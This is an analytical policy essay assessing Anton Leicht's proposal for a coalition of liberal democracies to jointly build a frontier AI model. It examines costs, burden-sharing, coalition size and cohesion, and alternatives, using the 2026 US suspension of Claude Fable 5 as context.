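# A coalition of liberal democracies for a joint frontier AI project: its size, its unity and the risk of members leaving

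## What is being proposed, and why do its supporters look to democracies?

In a joint frontier project, several governments fund and oversee a single organisation that trains a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) sets out how a group of countries could run such a project without the United States. He thinks a coalition of liberal democracies is most likely to balance "the required scale and cohesion". Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and writes a blog on AI policy.

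Scale here means the money, chips, energy, talent and bargaining power that a group can bring together. Cohesion means how far the members agree on aims, and how far each can expect the others to stay once membership becomes a burden. The two conflict because each new member adds public money and engineers, but also another parliament and another government that needs something from Washington.

A liberal democracy here means a state with free elections, protected civil liberties, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. A middle power is a country with substantial wealth or technology that is neither the United States nor China. Many countries are both, but some are only one. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) lists Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as middle powers that are not democracies, while the United States is a democracy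 but not a middle power. All the middle powers are far behind the United States and China in AI. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, a think-tank proposal from early 2026, those two countries together produced 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, and the rest of the world produced 13.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Leicht published his essay within days of the event that prompted it. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.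 The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody but kept its older models running.

The Commerce Department, led by Secretary Howard Lutnick, issued the order using export-control law. The department can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. The rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The word "export" is also a problem. Giving a foreigner controlled technology on American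 soil counts as exporting it, but somebody who prompts a model never sees its code or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Commerce could answer that access amounts to transfer, because a rival can query a model many thousands of times and train its own on the replies. A lawsuit filed on 23 June contests the department's reading of the law.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, says that weaker, commercially available models could find the same flaws. Its two weeks of talks with the government led to a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

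Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable the next day, after customers had been without it for just under three weeks. In his announcement, quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), Lutnick referred to agreement across the US government and to strengthening "America's leadership in AI".

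Allied governments had spent much of that time asking for exceptions. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, reported on 22 June that Britain and the EU were both lobbying. The administration seemed likely to refuse Britain, and talks with the EU about a "trusted partner" scheme had produced no commitment. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI was now infrastructure like electricity, and that whoever controls somebody else's infrastructure can unplug it (Fortune, 2026). Many European politicians drew the same conclusion.

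### From unreliable access to a model of one's own

Leicht builds an argument on that worry. Some of its steps are better supported than others, so it helps to take them one at a time.

Leicht begins by assuming that frontier models will decide how strong a country is, economically and militarily. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained how a lead of a few months could matter that much. Such a lead mostly wouldn't matter that much today. If a European firm learns of a new material some months after an American one, and both then need two years to manufacture a product, the delay makes little difference. But as firms automate testing and manufacturing, the firm that starts first also gets its results first and uses them in the next round, so its lead compounds. Leicht's assumption is therefore a forecast about a faster economy than the present one,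 and he says himself that the effects are not catastrophic in the near term.

The second step in the argument is that no ally can count on access to American AI. Leicht argues that the US executive increasingly controls the frontier and acts on improvised evidence, for domestic reasons, with Congress too paralysed to restrain it. Economic ties won't bind a government like that. The Fable order fits this description fairly well. Fortune (2026) called it the first American use of export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. It quoted Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, as saying he could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic in particular or had become extreme security hawks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary whose bureau administers the rules, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency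 review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Gold reported that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. However, Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which counts against the argument but which Leicht could not have known when he wrote.

In the interview, with Fable still offline, he conceded that the episode was "a red herring" in a discussion of whether allies would get equal treatment, because American customers had lost the model along with British ones. The essay had already described the allies as collateral damage of a domestic decision in Washington, so this is more a clarification than a retreat, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the episode.

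That concession needs qualifying. The order named only foreigners, and Americans lost Fable because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that could check nationality could have kept serving Americans, and allied customers would then have faced the discrimination they avoided in June. When Mythos 5 began to return, Anthropic restored it first to a set of US organisations, while international partners waited. Tom Reed, who conducted the interview, also raised a Wired report that the administration had acted partly because Anthropic gave Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials accused of ties to China. If the report is right, an ally's firm was more central to the affair than "collateral damage" suggests.

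Whether the Fable suspension counts as discrimination matters because of the policy Leicht prefers. He wants middle powers to host data centres for American AI companies in return for a written guarantee of access to the same models as the American market. He points out that the suspension would not have breached such a guarantee. But a country holding one would still have lost the model. The guarantee would protect it from being treated worse than Americans, but would not help if Washington turned off a model for everyone.

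Leicht concludes from these two premises that a country in this position needs its own frontier model. He rejects the cheaper option of a fast follower, a developer that stays some months behind the frontier. If Washington locks the best models away, he argues, followers can no longer see or copy what they are meant to follow, and second place gives little protection anyway. If Washington keeps selling access, buying it is cheaper. This argument seems to overlook short interruptions like the one in June, which was neither a lasting lockdown nor open sale. A domestic model some months behind would be a reasonable backup for an outage of a few weeks. Leicht does accept that followers have a few uses, including secure access for work that doesn't need a frontier model, but he doesn't think they would be enough in the worst case, and he is probably right about that.

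Finally, he argues that the project needs several countries rather than one. Capital markets outside the United States are too shallow to fund the attempt, so governments would have to, and he doubts that any single government could afford his rough estimate of $500 billion over four years. A project that Washington dislikes would also invite pressure in areas well beyond AI, such as trade or security cooperation, and he thinks only a committed bloc could hope to withstand it.

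Leicht's case for a large bloc is much stronger than his case that democracies would give it cohesion, and his essay says surprisingly little about why the members should be democracies. He lists what various democracies could bring (Europe its fiscal and industrial base, Canada and Britain their researchers, Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain) and warns against recruiting half-hearted members who might later accept a better offer from Washington. He describes the governments he ends up with as "value-aligned", and in the 80,000 Hours interview he speaks of "somewhat aligned liberal democracies" with "a fairly even value floor". He seems to treat democracy as a sign that governments want similar things, and so as a rough guide to which of them will get along. He offers no evidence that elections and courts make a government more likely to stay in an expensive project,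 and he worries in the same essay about "fickle electorates".

### A plan that its author expects to fail

Leicht tells readers that they can take his essay either as a programme to send to their superiors or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which listing everything that independence at the frontier requires makes clear why no government will do it. Near the end he agrees that no government will, so he should not be counted among the plan's campaigners, though he thinks it would be worth doing if the politics allowed it.

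He was blunter in the interview, where he said he expects that the project "does not happen". For now he would rather see allies specialise in what they do well and tie themselves into the American supply chain. He would change his mind if both the deals that trade data centres for access failed, for example because Washington blocked them, and governments showed real political will for the alternative. He thinks the Fable affair made the failure of those deals more likely, because it made export controls on models a serious option in Washington.

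### With the United States or without it

Leicht's design is one of several, and they differ most on whether the United States should be a member. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues for a US-led coalition of democracies. Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, also led by the United States. In both designs, the United States would supply most of the scale, and the open question is what the allies would get for joining.

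The other group of proposals leaves out the United States. A blueprint from researchers at Oxford describes how middle powers could pool their resources to develop advanced AI. The proposal for an "Airbus for AI" borrows from the aircraft maker that several European governments backed when none of their national manufacturers could match the American ones. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a "CERN for AI" with Europe at its core, named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Leicht's plan also belongs to this group, and stands out for requiring the methods that the leading American companies already use.

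The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a wider club of AI middle powers, convened by the EU, that includes India alongside Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Members would share the cost of frontier development. They would also bet on alternative technical approaches, hoping that a breakthrough would make the frontier cheaper to reach. Leicht calls such bets long shots because, if a better method exists, a company with far more computing power will probably find it first.

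### What governments have said so far

During the suspension, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, urged the EU to form a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain to pool computing capacity, Fortune reported. This was one legislator's proposal, and it concerned chips and data centres more than a shared model. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has since come closer to proposing a joint AI project, though his call for coalitions is still some way from a budget or a treaty. In a London speech in autumn 2026, he called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure, democratic AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House.

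Two larger joint statements from the same autumn propose something else. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and the European Commission. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) summarises its demands as mandatory testing before release, common standards, and work towards a possible UN institution to set and verify them. The statement is not binding. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it but Britain and France did not, so at least on oversight, the group that formed was not made up only of democracies.

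The United States leads the second statement, the San Francisco Declaration, which is part of an American initiative called Pax Silica. Ten governments signed it on 15 November and undertook to protect the technologies and supply chains on which advanced AI depends. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists Britain, Japan and South Korea among the signatories. Leicht doubted that these three countries would join a project without the United States because of their ties to it. Australia, which he had counted among the likely founders along with Canada and the EU, also signed. Signing doesn't stop a country from joining a separate project later, but it suggests that these governments are putting their relationship with the United States first.

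## What would the project cost, and could one country pay for it?

Leicht's $500 billion estimate is the sum of seven items, and more than half would go on chips and the buildings that house them. He writes that he is no expert on either and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", but he is fairly confident the order of magnitude is right.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
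|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, in data centres that draw 5–6 gigawatts |
| Compensation for voters and industries | 80 | Cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, money for people whom the project makes worse off |
| Staff | 65 | Some 3,150 founders, researchers and engineers, and the shares they would forfeit by leaving American labs |
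| Rented compute | 25 | Chips to work on until the project's own data centres open |
| Existing AI companies | 25 | Roughly half the sector in the member countries, such as France's Mistral |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion of electricity and $10 billion of grid improvements and power stations |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Each chip would cost between $92,000 and $100,000, including its share of the building. Leicht based the number of chips on the compute (chips and data centres for training and running AI models) that one large American lab has already scheduled. He assumes that the project would pay more per chip than the big American cloud companies do, because it would have to pay extra for construction expertise and buy chips when they are already scarce. Until its own data centres opened, the project would take over government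 supercomputers and rent whatever other compute it could find. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for one of xAI's clusters, the $25 billion for renting would last 20 months.

The staff budget contains a mistake. Leicht sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but over four years that comes to between $3 billion and $4.8 billion. Correcting this lowers the total by only about 1%. The largest part of the staff budget is $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million per person per year. Pay has to be this high because American labs offer shares that may rise sharply in value, and a government project would have to match them in cash. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site with figures from 2025, gives a more hopeful picture of talent, reporting that 87 of the 100 most-cited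 AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who have already moved abroad to work for American companies, whom the project would have to lure back.

Leicht's $3 billion electricity budget looks too small. Data centres that draw 5.5 gigawatts around the clock use about 48 terawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a low price by European standards, that costs $2.9 billion, so the budget would cover roughly one year at full load. The real bill might be two or three times as high, though still small compared with the cost of the chips.

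The $500 billion would pay for reaching the frontier, but the further cost of staying there after the four years matters more. Leicht expects the project to release a frontier model about two years after its launch, and writes that having one "helps for about three months". The project would then have to train another while learning to sell the first. He expects governments to keep subsidising the project for the foreseeable future, and hopes they can eventually recover some of the cost by selling shares in the lab.

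In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht guessed that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer and the American labs further ahead. He made the original estimate in June 2026, so by his reckoning a coalition that agreed at the end of that year would need $600 billion. He fears that governments would then have to negotiate again, and that the project would need $1 trillion by the time they had found $600 billion.

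### The bill as a share of GDP

Spread evenly over four years, the cost is $125 billion a year. The table shows this as a share of 2026 GDP, using the International Monetary Fund's forecasts. The last row covers Leicht's full preferred group except Taiwan, whose inclusion he thinks is unrealistic.

| Who pays | GDP in 2026 ($ trillion) | $125 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2.2 | 5.6% |
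| Canada | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| France | 3.6 | 3.5% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 2.9% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.5 | 2.3% |
| EU, Canada and Australia | 27.4 | 0.46% |
| EU, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea | 38.5 | 0.32% |

The forecasts use market exchange rates, which is appropriate because most of the hardware would come from an American company, but it also means they change as currencies rise and fall. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Projected to Rank 6th in 2027 GDP, behind India, U.K*, Japan is expected to fall in the rankings mainly because of the weak yen. A weaker yen would also make the same chips cost the Japanese government more.

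Canada and South Korea seem very unlikely to spend 5% of GDP on this every year in peacetime. Germany's 2.3% is more plausible. Leicht writes that no government could fund the project alone, but this is hard to reconcile with his comparison of its total cost to special debt packages that Germany has taken on before. Germany could probably borrow the money, but it would be staking all of it on one technical project that might produce nothing usable. Governments that borrow to build railways can be much surer of getting what they paid for.

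Sharing the cost would bring it below half a percent of GDP, but Europe would still pay most of it. Leicht thinks the most likely coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia. If they paid in proportion to GDP, the EU would owe about $416 billion, Canada $45 billion and Australia $39 billion. Germany's share of the EU's bill would be about $100 billion, more than Canada and Australia would pay together. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand would cut the EU's bill to just under $300 billion.

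The EU also has no single treasury that could pay for the project. According to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a proposal from the American think tank Brookings, Europe is rich enough to contribute much more than it does but has no agreed way to raise the money. Every member state must approve the EU's long-term budget, and changes to the EU's revenue also need national ratification. Repayments of the EU's pandemic borrowing, which begin in 2028, will take up part of the long-term budget. Brookings suggests a joint European bond for AI but expects legal challenges to it. National governments could pay directly instead, but each would need its parliament's approval.

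### What governments are spending now

Existing public programmes are far smaller. In February 2025 the EU announced that it would try to mobilise €200 billion (about $233 billion) for AI, including €20 billion for large data centres that it calls gigafactories. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven of them. The EU would supply about half of that and national governments the rest, and they hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. If all of this money arrives, the gigafactories would have €30 billion (about $35 billion), or 7% of Leicht's total. The first sites will probably not operate until the middle of 2028.

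Counting chips gives a more direct comparison. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000. Noetra, a Japanese venture backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Each number is less than 1% of the 3 million in Leicht's plan, although a Rubin chip is more powerful than a Blackwell one. According to the article on the OECD's site, the first five gigafactories were expected to hold over 100,000 chips each. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have a little under a quarter of what Leicht wants, spread across seven sites.

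South Korea seems to have achieved a lot with a national programme. Its government supports several domestic consortia that compete to build a general-purpose model. By the science ministry's count, South Korea produced eight of the models from 2025 that the research organisation Epoch AI lists as notable, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. It added four more in the first half of 2026. Brookings finds this striking given the resources involved, but says that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. A single rich country can evidently build respectable models for a small fraction of $500 billion, but not frontier ones. Noetra is aiming to build models for robots, factories and infrastructure rather than reach the frontier of general-purpose AI, and plans its main releases for around 2028 and 2030.

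### Is $500 billion too little or too much?

Large American technology companies spend far more than the project would. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. At the third quarter's pace, the four would spend the equivalent of Leicht's four-year budget in about seven months. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Financial Times. The project would spend about that much on hardware in four years.

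The roughly $700 billion that Brookings cites for 2026 would be 2.6% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, and 1.8% of the wider group's. These economies are large enough to spend that much, so Brookings overstates the case when it concludes that no coalition of middle powers can hope to approach such sums dollar for dollar. But their parliaments probably wouldn't vote for it, so the conclusion is likely to hold in practice.

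Leicht thinks the comparison is misleading anyway, because American companies need a large part of their compute for inference, or running finished models for customers. The OECD article compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. American companies serve billions of people, while the project would have few users in its first years.

It is hard to tell how much this would save. The OECD article puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years, and concludes that a coordinated group could afford it. Canada could afford that alone. Leicht warns that figures for a final training run leave out most of what a lab does. A lab also needs compute for experiments before the run, for further training after it, and for the AI agents that now write and run much of its code. Running those agents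 is inference, so a lab without customers still has plenty of inference to do. Leicht allots the project about as much compute as one American lab has scheduled, assuming that it needs less for customers and perhaps more for research. He doesn't say how much of a lab's compute customers use, and if the share is large, his figure is too high. The saving would also be temporary, because member governments and their companies would want to use the finished model, and somebody would have to pay for the chips to run it.

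Meta may be a fairer comparison than all four companies together. It plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, slightly more than the project would spend in an average year, yet Leicht himself describes its AI lab as struggling. Spending this much doesn't guarantee a frontier model, even for a company that already has engineers and data centres.

American spending could also fall, which would slow progress at the frontier and free up chips. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results, Finance.ua reports, and Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion for the quarter. However, their spending plans have barely changed. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that supply is still short.

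Leicht's estimate is more likely too low than too high. The strongest reason to lower it is that it includes $80 billion for compensation, and he notes that some governments were considering such measures anyway. But by his own figure for the cost of delay, a delay would cancel that saving within six months, and staying at the frontier would add further costs.

### Would something cheaper do?

Leicht rejects building a fast follower, the obvious way for a country to spend much less by aiming lower. In the interview he distinguished two kinds. The first is an independent lab that does everything an American lab does, a few months later. He thinks it would cost almost as much and would never have a model that anyone preferred to buy. The second learns from frontier models, for instance by distillation, which means training on a better model's answers. This is cheaper but requires access to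 the better model.

Leicht's case against the independent lab is weaker than it looks. He compares the frontier project to an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to make money. By that reasoning, a model four months behind needn't make money either. His remaining argument is that being slightly slower saves almost nothing, but he gives no figures, and China's record suggests otherwise. According to the OECD article, China had 15% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, while American firms had nearly three-quarters. Yet Brookings describes Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, as near the frontier, so a developer can apparently stay fairly close with much less compute. But Leicht counts the Chinese labs as followers, and if they keep up partly by distillation, a closed American frontier would take away some of that advantage.

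Leicht and his interviewer mostly discuss a lag of four months, but he thinks an exclusive American lead might be closer to twelve. Governments could do most of their work with a model four months behind, but a year's lag would be dangerous in cyber defence, where an attacker with the newer model might find flaws that the defender's model misses. The gap could also widen, because a lab with better coding agents improves its next model faster.

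Even a cheap project that only followed the frontier might antagonise Washington, especially if it released its weights. American officials would then have only four months to prepare for each dangerous capability before anyone, including terrorists, could download a model that had it. American companies would have the same four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

Guy Ward-Jackson (2026), in *The Future's Not Set*, doesn't defend the fast follower either. He wants middle powers to start by pooling their chokepoints, the stages of the chip supply chain that only a few firms or countries control, and using them to bargain for access to American models. If that failed, they could use the same alliance to build their own models. Washington could wreck either plan by drawing members away one at a time, so he would rather find out whether the group holds together before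 it spends $500 billion. He warns that AI may fragment into specialised models, which would make a huge investment in the frontier a costly mistake.

This order is sensible, but if Leicht is right about the price of delay, two years of bargaining would add about $400 billion to the project's cost. Even successful bargaining would produce only an access agreement, which would not have kept Fable online in June. But Leicht also expects no government to start building now. If he is right, Ward-Jackson's plan delays nothing, and a group that had bargained together for two years would be better prepared to build.

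Brookings would leave general-purpose AI to others and concentrate on models for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and factories, where buyers care who controls a system and American companies are less entrenched. Members would adapt other developers' open-weight models wherever they could do so safely. Brookings still expects the plan to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The plan is more modest than Leicht's, but its financing problem is nearly as large.

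The joint project could have the advantage of early customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed part of that spending in advance, suppliers could borrow against the orders, much as launch orders helped to finance Airbus. A frontier lab with nothing competitive to sell for two years would find it much harder to borrow this way.

### Being able to pay and being able to resist

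A country that could afford the project might still be unable to get the chips. Washington can require Nvidia, an American company, to obtain a licence for what it sells abroad. Even Noetra's modest cluster will depend on American permission. Washington could also stop American labs from selling the project the coding agents it would need at the start. Leicht expects wider American pressure, which could extend to intelligence sharing and Ukraine.

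The case of the Dutch company ASML shows how little protection a single asset gives. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Ward-Jackson calls this as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could hope to hold, but he finds that it gave almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and, if anything, attracted more American pressure. He attributes this to "escalation dominance", meaning that whatever Europe withheld, Washington could respond more painfully in security, finance or trade.

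A smaller project, however, needs less protection. A country that wants 27,500 chips might get them in a few deliveries and keep some spares. Brookings recommends such stockpiles, with open-weight models as a fallback, and together these would probably be enough for a country to withstand an interruption like the one in June. But Leicht's project needs 3 million chips over four years, so deliveries would have to continue just as the project began to succeed, when Washington would have the most reason to stop them.

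For a country like Germany, American pressure is a better argument for a coalition than the cost. Germany could perhaps raise $500 billion, but it could not withstand four years of that pressure alone. Canada would need partners both to pay for the project and to withstand the pressure. But partners who won't act together wouldn't give either country much protection, and Ward-Jackson concedes that Europe has not yet seriously tried to combine its separate assets into joint leverage. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain to pressure others at all.

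## Why not include every willing country?

Every country that joins reduces the bill for the others and adds to their bargaining power, but Leicht objects to admitting every country willing to pay because a larger group is harder to hold together. Economists have studied when size has this effect, and their work also suggests which countries a group could safely add.

### What an extra member costs the others

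Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, imagine a group of equally large countries that differ only in how much they value public goods. When one member spends money on these, the other members benefit too, while a country outside the union gets nothing from it. A member's welfare is

y − g + a × H(G)

where y is its income, g is what it spends on public goods and a is how much it cares about them. G is its own spending plus a fraction b of what each other member spends. H turns G into a benefit that grows more slowly as G gets larger.

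In the simplest version, a rigid union, all N members must spend the same amount g, so G is g × [1 + b(N − 1)]. With 13 members and b at one half, a euro of spending per member does each of them as much good as seven euros would outside the union. But members choose g by majority vote, so the country whose preferred amount is in the middle gets what it wants, and most of the others get too much or too little. Countries join if they gain more from their partners' spending than they lose from this compromise, so those with preferences far from the middle stay out.

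Existing members face a similar choice when a country applies to join. They would benefit from its spending, but its vote may shift the group's median position, so a majority will admit it only if the shift is small. If admission must be unanimous, as in the EU, the member whose preferences are furthest from the applicant's can block it. Two applicants with opposite preferences can be easier to admit than one, because together they leave the median unchanged.

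A joint frontier project would gain from size mostly by splitting a very large cost among more members. Alesina and colleagues credit earlier work by Alesina and Enrico Spolaore on the size of countries with a similar trade-off, between economies of scale and differences among citizens. The two models differ, but in both a larger group saves money or shares more benefits while its common policy suits each member less.

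Suppose a project costs 500 in total and is worth 90 to each of n equal members. Each member pays 500/n and loses a further 3n because the project does things that member would not have chosen.

| Members | Each pays | Each loses to disagreement | Each gains overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 15 | −25.0 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 24 | 3.5 |
| 13 | 38.5 | 39 | 12.5 |
| 15 | 33.3 | 45 | 11.7 |
| 22 | 22.7 | 66 | 1.3 |
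| 30 | 16.7 | 90 | −16.7 |

The combined loss is smallest with about 13 members, when each member nets about 12.5. With fewer than 8 members the project is too expensive, and with more than 22 the members disagree too much. The founders would want to stop at 13, but the total benefit peaks at 15 because the fourteenth and fifteenth countries would gain more than the existing members would lose. So founders can have a selfish reason to turn away a country whose membership would benefit the group as a whole.

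If the loss from disagreement is 6n instead of 3n, no group size is worthwhile. Even in the best group, which has nine members, each member is about 20 worse off than if it had not taken part. A modest increase in the loss, from 3n to slightly above 4n, is enough to make the project not worth doing.

Slow negotiations could have the same effect. If delay costs as much as Leicht said in his interview with Reed, an extra year of talks would raise the cost in the example from 500 to 700. With disagreement still at 3n, even a group of the best size would then lose slightly.

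### What the example leaves out

A government can't use any of these numbers to decide how many partners to look for, mainly because the members would be very unequal. If the EU, Canada and Australia paid in proportion to GDP, the EU would pay 83% of the bill. New Zealand would pay very little, but with an equal vote it could cause as much disagreement as Japan. The Netherlands might be worth including for ASML's machines, whatever it paid. It is also unclear how to count the EU, which is one member if Brussels can act for it and 27 if every national government has to approve the budget.

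Disagreement also depends more on who the members are than on how many there are. Norway would probably bring less disagreement to a European project than Saudi Arabia would. The example also gives each member the same 90 no matter how many others share the model, but part of a frontier model's military value is that rivals don't have it. Each extra government with access to the weights is another place they could be stolen from. Finally, the example treats joining as a single decision, but members could leave halfway through.

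Alesina and colleagues argue that a union will attract at least as many members, and usually more, if it commits in advance to a short list of common policies rather than leaving the list open, because countries fear that the majority will keep extending its powers. A treaty could therefore limit the project to training a model and let each government decide how its own hospitals and ministries use it. This would help, but members would still have to agree on who holds the weights, what the model refuses to do and when to release it, which are probably the questions on which Sweden and the United Arab Emirates would disagree most.

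### India, Brazil and the Gulf states

The most tempting additions to Leicht's group are other middle powers. India's economy is about as large as Japan's. If India joined a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, and every member paid in proportion to its GDP, the others' bills would fall by about a seventh. India is much poorer per person, though, so its government would find the same share of GDP harder to spare. Brazil gets most of its electricity from hydropower, wind and solar, and could host data centres. The Gulf states have cheap energy and sovereign wealth funds worth trillions of dollars.

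Gulf money is attractive mainly because a monarch there can commit a wealth fund without asking a parliament or worrying about the "fickle electorates" that trouble Leicht. The rich democracies could pay too, but only if their parliaments voted for it.

The better argument against giving a Gulf monarchy full membership is that it could use the model to watch its population. If it held a copy of the weights and enough chips, its partners would have no practical way to stop it. Courts and an opposition might stop a democratic government from doing this, though not reliably. This objection would apply even if the monarchy paid every instalment on time. Leicht tends to conflate it with the separate question of whether democracies keep their commitments better.

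India and Brazil are harder to exclude on principle, since both hold competitive elections. The European Council on Foreign Relations includes India in its proposed club. Both countries belong to BRICS alongside China and Russia, and would probably resist a project that treated China or Russia as an adversary. India has also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration and may not want to risk its ties to Washington. But Australia, Japan and South Korea have signed it too, and Leicht would admit all three. He may be right that India's aims differ more from Europe's than Japan's do, but he needs to argue this country by country, because being a democracy doesn't settle whether a country should be admitted.

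### Paying for access without a vote

Under Leicht's proposal, middle powers outside the close alliance could help fund the project in exchange for guaranteed access one level below the members'. They would not get full votes, because he wants to keep decisions manageable.

Alesina and colleagues suggest the same device for the EU. A member without a vote can't shift the middle, so existing members have no reason to keep it out. In the invented example, non-voting funders would reduce the 500 without adding to the 3n, so the founders could admit as many as they liked.

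Outsiders would get a much worse deal. If India paid for access, it would depend on foreign governments' promise not to turn the model off, as European governments now depend on Washington. Leicht thinks no ally can rely on that promise from the United States. He gives India no reason to think Brussels would keep it during a crisis, when computing power was short and European voters wanted their own hospitals and banks served first. India could ask for its own copy of the weights, but that would effectively make it a member.

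A second supplier would still give India some protection. Washington and Brussels would be unlikely to cut it off at the same time, and each would know that India could turn to the other. The project may therefore be able to sell access as insurance. But buyers probably wouldn't pay a large part of $500 billion before the project has a working model, so this middle course would help more with running costs than with the initial investment.

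### An open research consortium

Giving everybody the results is another way to avoid arguments about votes. In an open research consortium, such as Project Tapestry, institutions from many countries can work together without first forming a political bloc. If the consortium releases the weights, each country can adapt its own copy to its languages and laws. Members then have much less to disagree about, and the group can be very large.

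An open-weights project would be difficult to fund. In the economists' model, only members benefit from what the union spends, which gives countries a reason to join and pay. Open weights remove that reason, because a country that contributes nothing can download the same AI model. Universities and companies might still contribute for prestige or to train their staff. Their contributions could well cover a model costing tens of millions of dollars, but they seem very unlikely to pay for 3 million chips.

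A consortium also cannot recall weights once they are public. If the model proved good at finding software vulnerabilities, every member would have helped give that capability to anyone who wanted it. Openness therefore suits specialised models, or those somewhat behind the frontier, better than the kind of model Leicht wants. A group of democracies could support a consortium like this alongside a closed project, at a small fraction of the closed project's cost.

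### A project led by the United Nations

Forethought, which favours a US-led coalition, gives reasons in two notes to prefer a narrower group over a project open to every state. It describes both notes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a much more dramatic scenario than Leicht's essay does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If AGI rapidly designed better versions of itself, the first project to build it might gain such an advantage that it became, in effect, a world government. Forethought wants several governments on the project's board, to make it harder for any one leader to seize control, but it doesn't want every government there.

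Its first premise is that a global project is not feasible because the United States would have to give up too much power. Campaigning for one might even backfire if it left Washington to build AGI alone. This is probably true of a project that includes the United States, but a coalition without it would not require Washington to give up any power. Global membership would be a problem for that coalition for a different reason, because nearly 200 governments would have to agree on a budget while the price kept rising.

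Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds that a UN-led project would be more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each have a veto. The seriousness of this risk depends on the project's design. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own board of governors and does most of its work without the Council, and a UN agency for AI could be set up the same way. It would still have trouble buying American chips if Washington opposed it, and it would have to decide how to allocate votes. If each country had one vote, a country of three million people would have over 100 times the voting power per person of the United States, which Forethought considers arbitrary and undemocratic.

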